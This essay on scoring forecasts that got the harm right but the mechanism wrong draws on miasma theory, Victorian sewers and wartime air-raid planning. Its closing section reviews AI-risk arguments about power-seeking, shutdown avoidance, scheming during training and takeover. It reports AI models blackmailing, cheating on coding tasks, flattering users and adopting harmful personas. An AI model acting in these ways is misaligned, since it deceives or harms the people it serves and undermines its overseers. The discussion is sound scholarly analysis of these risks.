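Several of Stoll's forecasts were clearly wrong. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995, and daily newspapers in most rich countries have lost more than half their circulation since 2000. People in the United States now work roughly a quarter of their paid days from home. Stoll was perhaps right that there was no trustworthy way to send money online in 1995, but he wrongly expected the problem to last.

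Quartz also marks the claim about teachers wrong, although it concedes that online learning did not replace classrooms. It says Stoll declared that the internet would fail, but the subtitle in Elon University's record contains the milder claim that cyberspace "isn't and never will be nirvana".

The harassment claim was also about the present, since Stoll was describing Usenet, an early message board. If we read it as a forecast that harassment would persist as more people came online, it did well. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 41% of American adults said they had experienced online harassment. The causal entry is easy to fill in because nobody can be harassed online without a network, but it would be much harder if the harm class included all harassment.

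Some defenders give Stoll too much credit. Axios' *A much lambasted forecast proves out* (2017) relays the argument that fake news bots, the 2016 election and China's blocked internet proved him right. But the passage it quotes is about harassment and anonymous threats, and state censorship is almost the opposite of his complaint that everybody could speak.

The evidence on whether the internet isolates people has changed direction more than once. Robert Kraut and colleagues (1998) followed 73 Pittsburgh households in their first years online and found that people who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and talked less with their families. When the team returned to the same people a few years later, most of these effects had disappeared. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and those users spent more time with friends and family.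 This result supports Stoll on one website but is weak evidence about the whole internet, which people also use to arrange to meet.

A grader who also read *Silicon Snake Oil*, the book Stoll published the same week as the essay, would find a reassurance that failed badly. Stoll expected "simple obscurity" and the cost of gathering information to protect people's privacy. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes this beside his view that video on demand would "remain a dream".

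Stoll's errors about use also weaken his warnings about harm. A reader who believed that nobody would shop, work or read the news online would have had little reason to prepare for large-scale online threats. Stoll took the mockery well. In a later comment, reproduced in von Gehlen's *Warum das Internet scheitern wird*, he called the essay a "howler" and said he had been arguing against people who thought the internet would solve everyone's problems.

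### When to record "unresolved"

Before looking at the evidence, a grader should write down how large an effect would count as the harm and what kind of study could show that the technology caused it. The forecast is a match if the whole range of plausible effects is at least that large, and a miss if the whole range falls short. If the range includes effects on both sides of the threshold, or nobody has done a suitable study, the grader should record "unresolved".

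Suppose Marsh's forecast counts as correct only if each preschool year of television causes a loss of at least 0.05 standard deviations. Gentzkow and Shapiro rule out a loss of more than about 0.03, so the forecast is a miss. If the rule required only 0.02, the same study would leave the forecast unresolved. The grader has to base the threshold on what Marsh said, and "a nation of morons" surely implies a loss of more than 0.02.

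A study used to score a forecast also has to match its scale and duration. The feed experiments changed what some people saw for a few weeks or months, but Sunstein was writing about a whole society over many years. If politicians and newspapers have become more aggressive because aggression spreads well online, everyone in an experiment has already been affected, whichever feed they receive. The experiments can therefore count against one link in a mechanism without justifying a score of "miss" for the whole warning.

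When a claim is unresolved, the grader should publish the writer's score for each possible outcome instead of awarding half a mark. Suppose a writer in 2001 gave 80% to the claim that personalised news would divide the public, and the baseline was 50%. The writer gains 0.68 bits if the claim is true and loses 1.32 if it is false. Averaging these figures would require the grader to estimate how likely the claim is, so the result would mainly reflect the grader's own opinion. A grader who thought the claim 70% likely would put the writer slightly ahead of the baseline, while one who thought it 60% likely would put the writer behind.

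A reassurance that personalised news wouldn't divide the public is also unresolved. Each unresolved forecast should stay in the total, with a review date and a note of what evidence would settle it. For personalised news, that evidence might come from a study that changed the feeds of entire towns for several years, giving friends, local newspapers and candidates time to react.

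## Deciding how much to trust the forecaster and which precautions to take

Someone who was right about a harm but wrong about its mechanism will probably issue another warning, and other people will have to decide how seriously to take it. They may also have to choose precautions before anyone knows how the harm will happen. The two scores help with both decisions, but the scores from one forecast can't show whether the forecaster understood the danger or was lucky.

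### Reasons that survive a wrong mechanism

One way to look for understanding is to cross out the failed mechanism and see whether the forecaster's other reasons still lead to the harm. Lana passes this test. He argues that no city is secure "since our Ship may at any time be placed, directly over it" (Robert Hooke's translation, reprinted in Watson's *Three Prophetic Aeronautical Prints*), and that reason holds for anything that can fly over a city's walls, with or without copper spheres.

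The doctor who warned about wireless sets fails the test because radio waves were the only reason he gave for expecting children to lose sleep. He may have noticed tired children and then looked for an explanation, but a grader can only credit what he wrote.

How easy the forecast was also matters. Watson reproduces a print from about 1803 in which French troops attack England by balloon, by barge and through a Channel tunnel, and points out that such ideas were not surprising once balloons existed. Lana wrote more than a century before anyone had flown in a balloon, so he is harder to dismiss as lucky. But Watson goes too far in calling Lana's prediction "completely realized" in the Second World War, because Lana thought people on the ground could never hit back.

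### False theories that predicted well

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with abandoned theories that made good predictions. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, and they often cite those theories' success as evidence. Hilary Putnam, quoted in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy*, called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

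The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the best-known reply. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful but were false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He claimed that for every successful old theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were half a dozen successful ones whose entities we now reject. If false theories succeed so often, success looks like poor evidence of truth.

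Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos responded by splitting theories into parts and arguing that a successful prediction supports only the claims needed to derive it. Psillos argued that caloric theorists could have derived their successful predictions without assuming that heat is a material substance, so the failure of that assumption doesn't discredit the rest of the theory. A grader who split forecasts the same way would give Lana credit for his reasoning about walls but not for the spheres.

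Kyle Stanford objected that realists use hindsight to decide which parts of an old theory made it successful. They call a part true because it survives in the current theory, and they credit it with the old theory's success for the same reason. The two judgements are then almost certain to agree, whatever produced the success. An admirer of Lana who knows about the Blitz could make this mistake by searching the chapter for a sentence that fits and calling it central to the argument.

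Psillos replied that people can identify what made a theory successful without using its replacement. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the gradual shift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein could see which parts of the theory were responsible without relying on his own. Similarly, a grader can mark the claims an author used to predict the harm before comparing any of them with the outcome. This is easy with Lana, who introduces his reason with the word "since". Many authors don't mark their reasons so clearly, which makes Stanford's objection harder to answer.

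Peter Vickers proposed a stricter test that credits only the weakest claim that would still produce the prediction. For example, the claim that passengers are 50 kg too heavy contains the weaker claim that they are too heavy, which may be enough to produce the prediction. For Lana, the weakest claim is roughly that people will be able to carry weapons over a city's walls.

Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, argues that miasma theory defeats even this version. According to the theory, rotting matter gave off vapours (miasmas) that spread through the air and caused disease. William Farr, the chief statistician at the General Register Office, used it to predict that cholera would kill fewer people on higher ground, where the vapours would be thinner. His formula was

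c = c′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

where c is the cholera mortality at elevation e above the Thames, c′ is the mortality at another elevation e′, and a is a constant. If a were 10 feet, a district 30 feet above the river would have half the mortality of one at 10 feet. The formula fitted London's figures remarkably well, and the medical officer for Liverpool found that it held there too.

The theory also predicted that unhealthy districts would have dirtier air. The chemist Robert Angus Smith tested this by shaking air with distilled water and measuring the organic matter left in the water. He found about 22 times as much in some parts of Manchester as in others, and the districts with the dirtiest air had the highest death rates. Tulodziecki argues that all of these predictions depend on rotting matter as the cause and air as the carrier, and that the germ theory dropped both.

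The predictions seem to have succeeded because the supposed cause usually occurred alongside the real one. London's low districts tended to have the most polluted water, and crowded, smelly streets often had bad water too. A realist might argue that the weaker claim "filth harms people nearby, especially on low ground" would have predicted the general pattern, though not Farr's formula, but even that claim doesn't explain why low ground should be worse.

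Someone who avoided smelly, low-lying districts during an epidemic really would have been safer. This wasn't pure luck, though it didn't come from understanding the mechanism either. The precaution would stop working if anything separated the smell from the polluted water, such as moving the sewage out of the streets and into the river.

### What one correct warning is worth

A forecaster's theory "tracks" a hazard if it tends to predict harm where there is real danger, even if it is sometimes wrong about the cause. Suppose that before checking any forecasts, a grader thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster has such a theory. Suppose also that a tracking theory is right about the harm 70% of the time, while a guess is right 30% of the time.

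If the harm occurs as forecast, the chance that the theory tracks the hazard is

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.14 / 0.38

or about 37%. Now suppose that the mechanism turns out to be wrong. This happens 40% of the time when a tracking theory is right about the harm, and 80% of the time when a guess is. The chance becomes

(0.14 × 0.40) / (0.14 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.80) = 0.056 / 0.248

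or about 23%, close to where it started.

| What the grader has learned | Chance that the theory tracks the hazard |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Right about the harm, mechanism not yet known | 37% |
| Right about the harm, wrong about the mechanism | 23% |
| Right about both | 64% |
| Wrong about the harm | 10% |

If a forecaster names the right harm but the wrong mechanism, the grader should raise the probability that their next claim about a harm is right only from 38% to 39%. The grader should therefore trust the next warning almost as little as one from a forecaster with no track record. Nine such results, from unrelated forecasts, would raise the probability that the forecaster has a tracking theory from 20% to 50%, but a single forecast that was right about both harm and mechanism would raise it above 50%.

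These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the harm was so unusual that a guess would be right only 5% of the time, the chance that the forecaster had real insight is still 64% after counting the wrong mechanism against him. The mechanism error also matters less if almost anyone would have made it. In 1670 nobody knew how to build a flying machine, so a person with real insight into air war was perhaps as likely as a guesser to get the means of lift wrong. If that likelihood is 80% for both, the error is not evidence against insight, and the chance stays at 37%. For both reasons, Lana probably deserves more trust than the basic calculation suggests.

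Peter Lewis made a related point against Laudan in 2001. Suppose that true theories always succeed, false ones succeed 5% of the time, and only one theory in 50 is true. By the same arithmetic, a successful theory has only about a 30% chance of being true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Success is still good evidence, since it raised the chance from 2%, but there are so many false theories that the few successful ones outnumber the true ones. In the same way, a long list of lucky prophets may only show that many people were guessing, so it doesn't show that correct forecasts are worthless as evidence.

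### Sewers built for the wrong reason

A wrong mechanism is more serious for people who have to act on a warning, because they may choose a remedy that depends on it. Sometimes the remedy works by luck. The Romans drained swamps because they thought disease entered the body with the air there, and this reduced malaria by removing the breeding grounds of mosquitoes (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*).

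Victorian London was less fortunate at first. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick called for better house drainage to get rid of noxious smells. Until 1815, London had barred household drains from its sewers, so people stored their sewage in cesspits. As flush toilets spread and the authorities abolished cesspits, the sewage went into the Thames instead. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) quotes Chadwick as calling this pollution "almost inappreciable" compared with the ill health caused by leaving waste in crowded districts.

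But Londoners drank from the Thames, so when the reformers removed the smell from people's houses, they put the real cause of cholera into the drinking water. Water companies drew from the river at low tide, when it was cleanest, but high tides carried sewage back upstream. Davenport and colleagues report that sewage in the piped water caused most of the large outbreaks in London's four cholera epidemics between 1831 and 1866. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* also concludes that discharging the sewers into the Thames made cholera worse.

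The same theory led to a much better system after the "Great Stink" of summer 1858, when the river smelled so bad that Parliament paid for new sewers. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed them to carry the sewage well downstream of the city before releasing it. Builders laid nearly 2,000 km of sewers over the next 20 years, and the Museum of London's *disease x* gives these works most of the credit for the fact that London has had no major cholera outbreak since 1866.

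That probably gives the sewers slightly too much credit. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, notes that the 1866 epidemic struck an area that Bazalgette's system did not yet protect. But since 1857 the law had required water companies to filter river water and take it from above the tidal stretch of the Thames. Davenport and colleagues say that a breach of these rules allowed the epidemic. Because the area lacked both protections, we can't tell from the epidemic which mattered more.

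Evidence from other towns suggests that sewers and water supplies worked best together. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, studied the largest English towns outside London between 1880 and 1909. They found that sewers alone could account for about 13% of the fall in mortality, and that sewers had more effect in towns that had also invested in water supplies. But the main sample is only 16 towns. Among historians who used other measures of investment, one credits public health spending with up to 60% of the improvement in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900, while others find no obvious link. Cholera had already disappeared from England by then, so these figures mostly concern other diseases.

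Miasma theory also delayed the discovery of the real mechanism. The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that water spread cholera, but officials had not accepted his argument when he died in 1858. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the reformers had a strong motive to reject the idea, since accepting it meant admitting that their sewers had helped spread cholera.

Hamburg suffered from a similar mistake as late as 1892. Max von Pettenkofer, a leading German hygienist, believed that the cholera germ had to change in dry, porous soil before it could make people ill, which implied that filtering water was useless. Hamburg drew unfiltered water from the Elbe above the city. Neighbouring Altona filtered its water, which it drew from below Hamburg, after the sewage of nearly 800,000 people had entered the river. According to *History of Sanitation*, cholera killed 8,605 people in Hamburg, or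 134 in every 10,000, and 328 in Altona, or 23 in every 10,000. The Hospital's *The Book World of Medicine and Science* reported in 1893 that on one street cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg water, while the houses with Altona water had no cases. People on both sides of that street breathed the same air, so it is hard to see how a miasma could explain the difference.

Rejecting miasma theory too completely also did harm. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin, who was still fighting the remains of the theory, argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Jimenez and colleagues describe how this view became orthodox and remained so even after researchers showed in 1962 that tuberculosis is airborne. In March 2020 the World Health Organization declared that COVID-19 was not airborne and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It did not promote ventilation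 until November. Some members of Jimenez's group had pressed the organisation to change its advice, so they are not neutral, but the dates support their account. Florence Nightingale, who believed in miasma, had ventilated her wards and moved the beds further apart. Both measures work against an airborne virus, even though her theory was wrong about cholera.

### Britain's air raid precautions

British officials in the 1930s had to prepare for bombing without knowing what form it would take. They expected gas attacks and mass panic, neither of which came, and about ten times as many deaths as occurred. Their experience therefore shows which precautions still worked when much of the forecast was wrong.

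| Precaution | Useful against high explosive? | Useful against gas? | Useful against panic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if orderly |
| Hospital beds | Yes | Yes | Not much |
| Shelters | Yes | Only if sealed | Probably |
| Gas masks | No | Yes | Perhaps, as reassurance |
| Troops at railway stations | No | No | Yes |

Gas masks were the precaution that most clearly depended on one mechanism, gas attack. Emmens reports in *Preparing For The Worst* that the government had issued about 38 million of them by 1940. A Home Office witness, quoted in *References to Unpublished Sources*, said in 1939 that "the main emphasis" of air raid precautions during the Munich crisis had been against gas. The masks may have helped to deter a gas attack, but they gave no protection from blast or falling masonry.

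Like the sewers, evacuation was a good measure planned partly for a mistaken reason. *The Expected Consequences* describes how the first evacuation committee, in 1931, saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London. That flight never came, but evacuation still worked because children were safer from explosives, fire and gas in a Devon village than in Stepney.

Hospital beds are also useful however people are hurt, but how many to prepare depends on the scale of the harm forecast. In September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing, an average of only 7,100 air raid casualties were in hospital on any one day. From October 1940 to March 1941, at the height of the bombing, the emergency service always had at least 70,000 empty beds. Hospitals had made room for this reserve at the outbreak of war by sending patients home untreated, as The Spectator (1950) recalled in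 a review of Richard Titmuss's official history. But the beds also helped people the planners had not had in mind. In the spring of 1940, the service took in about 32,000 sick and wounded servicemen from the army's retreat in France and Belgium.

The mistaken theory of panic, which rested partly on the crowds in London's Underground in 1918, hampered the provision of shelters. When the Second World War came, ministers at first had misgivings about using the stations as shelters, according to the RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection*. Londoners used them anyway, about 170,000 people by the museum's estimate, and the authorities eventually fitted bunks for 22,000. If ministers were worried about panic, they had mistaken a useful precaution for a sign of it.

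Other preparations depended almost entirely on the predictions of scale or panic. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities. The Home Office considered mass graves because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. The Ministry also asked the India Office to suggest an official with experience in the "management" of large masses of people to help plan relief for refugees from the raids.

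The most serious omission was emergency housing, although officials already had the figures to predict the need. *The Expected Consequences* reports that a government committee expected bombing to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year of a major war and badly damage at least a million more. At four people to a house, the destroyed houses alone would have left two million people homeless, close to the 2.25 million who had lost their homes, at least temporarily, by June 1941. But the committee was considering compensation for property, while the officials who planned for people were thinking about deaths, injuries and panic. Emergency housing would have been useful whether explosives or fire destroyed the houses.

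### A rule for choosing precautions

For each precaution, multiply the probability of each mechanism, given that the harm occurs, by the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent under that mechanism. Add the results, then multiply by the probability of the harm and by the loss it would cause:

expected benefit = P(harm) × loss × Σ P(mechanism given harm) × share prevented

A precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. If there isn't enough money for all such precautions, the best ones to fund are those with the most benefit per pound.

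The calculation is simpler when two precautions cost the same. Suppose a general precaution would prevent 30% of the harm whatever the mechanism, and a specific one would prevent 90% under one mechanism and none under the others. The specific precaution is better only if its mechanism has more than a one in three chance of being the cause, given that the harm occurs, because 0.30 / 0.90 is a third.

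The mechanism score grades this same conditional probability, so a forecaster's record should affect how much weight to give that probability. The school inspector who warned about bedroom wireless sets gave radio waves an 85% chance of being the mechanism, and 5% to each of the other three, including late listening. Suppose parents can either take the set out of the bedroom or screen the child's bed from radio waves, at the same cost. Removing the set prevents 80% of the lost sleep if the cause is radio waves or late listening. The screen prevents 95% of it, but only if the cause is radio waves.

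If the parents accept the inspector's probabilities, they should choose the screen, which would prevent 81% of the expected loss, compared with 72% for removing the set. But suppose he had previously been right about one harm and wrong about its mechanism, so that they give his theory only the 23% probability calculated earlier. They could then give his probabilities a weight of 23% and give the other 77% to a baseline that treats the four mechanisms as equally likely. Removing the set would now prevent 47% of the expected loss, and the screen only 37%. The parents would need to give his probabilities a weight of more than 65% for the screen to be the better choice. The children were in fact staying up to listen, so the screen would have done nothing.

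The rule doesn't always favour general precautions. Gas masks may well have been worth buying in 1938, because a gas attack was a real possibility and no other precaution on the list would have protected someone caught in one. Haldane complained at the time that the government's supporters exaggerated how safe its instructions would make people, while many of its opponents called masks completely useless. The planners erred by giving gas so much attention that they neglected needs, such as housing, that almost any kind of bombing would create.

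The share prevented can also be negative, meaning that a precaution increases the harm. Chadwick's plan to empty sewers into the Thames near the water companies' intakes would have reduced cholera if miasma theory had been true, but increased it if Snow was right that water carried the disease. Chadwick could have found the danger by asking what his plan would do if Snow was right. Bazalgette's sewers cost more than emptying drains into the nearest stretch of river, but they protected against being wrong about the mechanism, because they removed the smell from the city and also kept sewage away from most of its drinking water.

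Sometimes the best use of a little money is to find out which mechanism is correct. London's cholera statistics at first covered factors that miasma theorists thought important, such as the elevation of the land. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how Farr, who still believed in miasma but was interested in Snow's theory, began in 1853 to record where the victims got their water. When cholera struck Soho the following year, Snow traced the deaths to a water supply.

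## AI risk arguments whose mechanisms are disputed

Humans have not yet lost control of the world to an AI, so people who forecast that harm have to argue about its mechanism in advance. John Snow, by contrast, could trace cholera deaths to a water supply because people had already died. The best-known proposed mechanism is that AI systems will seek power, and several critics of this proposal still expect AI to cause serious harm in other ways.

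### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the power-seeking argument in six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
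2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, together causing, say, over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
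6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each of the six probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith put that probability at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022.

The third and fourth premises depend on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts the resulting danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it.

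A grader scoring Carlsmith's forecast would treat permanent disempowerment as the harm and power-seeking by misaligned systems as the mechanism. His 5% covers both together. He would probably give a higher chance to an AI catastrophe from any cause, since he notes that there are other routes to existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's forecast is easier to grade than most old warnings because it has a deadline, a probability and an intermediate threshold of a trillion dollars in damage. The threshold is useful because people may be unable to grade the forecast if its fifth premise, that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, comes true.

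### Wanting power and wanting it enough

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the instrumental convergence argument often conflate three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim, which is stronger than the other two.

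Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, to argue that an AI would disempower everyone to gain power, one has to show both that it would find power useful and that it would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

The usual explanation for why AI systems would disempower humanity is that they will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives little weight to not disempowering humanity, or that values something else enough to outweigh that concern.

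The training failures researchers have documented are much milder. An agent that earned reward for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

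That exchange is weak evidence, because a model may answer a moral question well and still behave badly when given a task and the tools to do it. Thorstad may also be setting too high a standard. He wants the argument to show that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about some deployed systems. If companies run millions of copies of many models, a rare failure might be enough to make the premise true. But the argument then needs an estimate of how rare the failure is, and the general usefulness of power doesn't provide one.

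### What the theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the claim about incentives on a mathematical footing. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As Thorstad presents it, the power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward at s itself, V\* is the total discounted reward from s under the best possible plan, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power therefore means being in a good position to collect future rewards, whatever those rewards turn out to be.

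Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards, and that keeping options open tends to be best. Suppose an agent can end up in any of five places, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about where it ends up. Five different rewards can be assigned to these places in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and in the other 96 the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

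Thorstad first objects that the result from Turner and colleagues is about shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense can also serve harmless aims. For example, an agent could seek the best position from which to save whales.

He also shows that the result is easy to reverse. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are four states outside it, the highest reward is in Dreamland in five sixths of the reward assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, and the engineers would have an easy solution. A clever agent might instead treat the 20 ways of counting sheep as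 nearly the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards shows little about which rewards it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more versions of him who prefer crime, but none of this makes it more likely that he could have grown up to be a criminal. A defender could reply that training an AI is less reliable than raising a child. That may well be true, but the theorems don't model training.

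### Counting schemers

Turner himself now rejects the use people made of his theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems and calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He mainly criticizes a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. In a later report, Carlsmith reasoned that a schemer could have almost any goal and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. In that sense there are "more" successful schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

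Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a small sample of the 100 million or so possible pairs. The functions that fit the sample but give wrong answers elsewhere vastly outnumber the ones that add correctly. If counting functions were a good guide to what training produces, nearly every network would memorise the sample and fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add. So even if most possible systems have some property, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce a system with it.

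According to Turner, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that nobody can validly count functions, but said he had always counted something else in his own arguments, such as settings of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Those settings would be better to count, since training changes them and many settings can produce the same function. Turner answers that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them, and reports that Hubinger agrees. If so, the counting argument is unproven, though Turner accepts that scheming could still occur for other reasons.

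Turner also limited his claim to models that learn mainly by imitating text and then receive light training from human feedback. When a reader asked about training an AI for a very long time by rewarding it for achieving outcomes in many environments, Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce it, though he doubted that disaster would follow by default. This exception matters more now than in 2024 because developers increasingly train models to work as autonomous agents.

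Turner still worries about people instructing AI agents to carry out large projects, competition pushing companies to automate their decisions, misuse by governments, and power and wealth accumulating in opaque systems and with their owners. Some of these could disempower most people even if no AI is motivated to seek power. A grader who treated his criticism of the scheming argument as a forecast that AI will be safe would misrepresent his view.

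### Amodei's alternative

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, rejects two opposite positions on whether AI might try to take over. One is that it can't happen, because AI does what people train it to do and has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei answers that developers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training an AI is more like growing something than building it.

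In its strong form, the power-seeking argument is that a model trained on many tasks for which power is useful will learn to seek power in general, and will inevitably do so at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". After more than a decade of working with AI, he has become wary of predicting its behaviour from first principles.

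He objects most to the unstated assumption that an AI pursues a single narrow goal and derives everything else from it. Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas, from the human writing they first learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these. Some defenders of the older argument reply that power is useful whether an AI has one goal or a hundred. They are right, but a system with a settled character might still refuse to use some effective means, just as Thorstad refuses to rob banks.

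Amodei still thinks the risk is real. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he writes. He argues that AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some will be destructive, at first to individuals and perhaps eventually to humanity. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel against people. It might take a moral idea too far and decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. It might also develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a human.

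This reason for concern does not depend on any one mechanism, much like Lana's argument that a city's walls cannot stop anything that flies over them. If science fiction turned out to have no effect on models, the other routes Amodei describes would remain. But the routes are not fully independent, because they all assume that training can give a model a lasting disposition that its developers neither intended nor noticed. A reliable way to shape a model's character, which Anthropic is trying to develop, might close several of them at once.

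The argument is also hard to score. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but he gives neither the probability nor a date by which the harm should occur. Without them, his forecast should gain or lose few points, whatever happens. He also has a commercial interest in concluding that the danger is serious but that a careful company can manage it, although his criticisms of the theory don't depend on that interest.

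One of his examples shows why a matching rule is necessary. He suggests that a model might seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. Carlsmith's fourth premise would then be true as worded, but not for the reason Carlsmith gave. This outcome counts as a match for the power-seeking argument if the rule requires only that AI seeks power, but as a miss if the rule requires that AI seeks power because power helps with its other goals.

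### Can anything count against the argument?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. They expect that once such an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about weaker AI, which leaves it "functionally unfalsifiable".

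*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a forecast in its title that would be proved wrong if somebody built superintelligent AI with current methods and everyone survived. But people deciding whether to build it can't wait for that test, so it is reasonable to ask what the book's theory predicts about existing AI systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct that they think their theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude, cheating on coding tasks, flattery by ChatGPT, and antisemitic remarks by the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare among chatbots, as it is among people.

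S.K., a commentator who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, offers stranger examples. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction that only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, and almost no human would respond to that by becoming MechaHitler. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be safe, because humans have committed genocide.

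Nobody wrote a matching rule for "alien" or "human" before seeing the behaviour. Blackmail looks human because people do it, and an obsession with spirals looks alien because few people have one, but a determined reader could put almost any misconduct in either category. To fix this, each side would have to write down now which future behaviour it would count against its own theory.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the failures are human-like, this mainly supports Amodei's position, because a model that learns its character from human writing should have human failings. The evidence would then count against alien drives as a mechanism without showing that the harm is unlikely. Barnett and colleagues also argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI with similar morals. S.K. answers that a brilliant human could not destroy humanity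 and rebuild civilisation alone, while AI systems could coordinate much more closely than people can.

Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would do so, think this means little because developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. S.K. replies that no current model could take over or survive without people, so none has had a real opportunity to carry out such a plot. The theory's defenders can treat misconduct as strong evidence for it and good conduct as weak evidence against it without contradicting themselves, but only if they say beforehand how often they expect each.

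Barnett and colleagues' best point is that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution can change only an organism's genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing the organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect training to shape an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people often break the sexual rules they grew up with. This is a good reason to doubt that training always works, but it doesn't answer the objection to comparing training with evolution.

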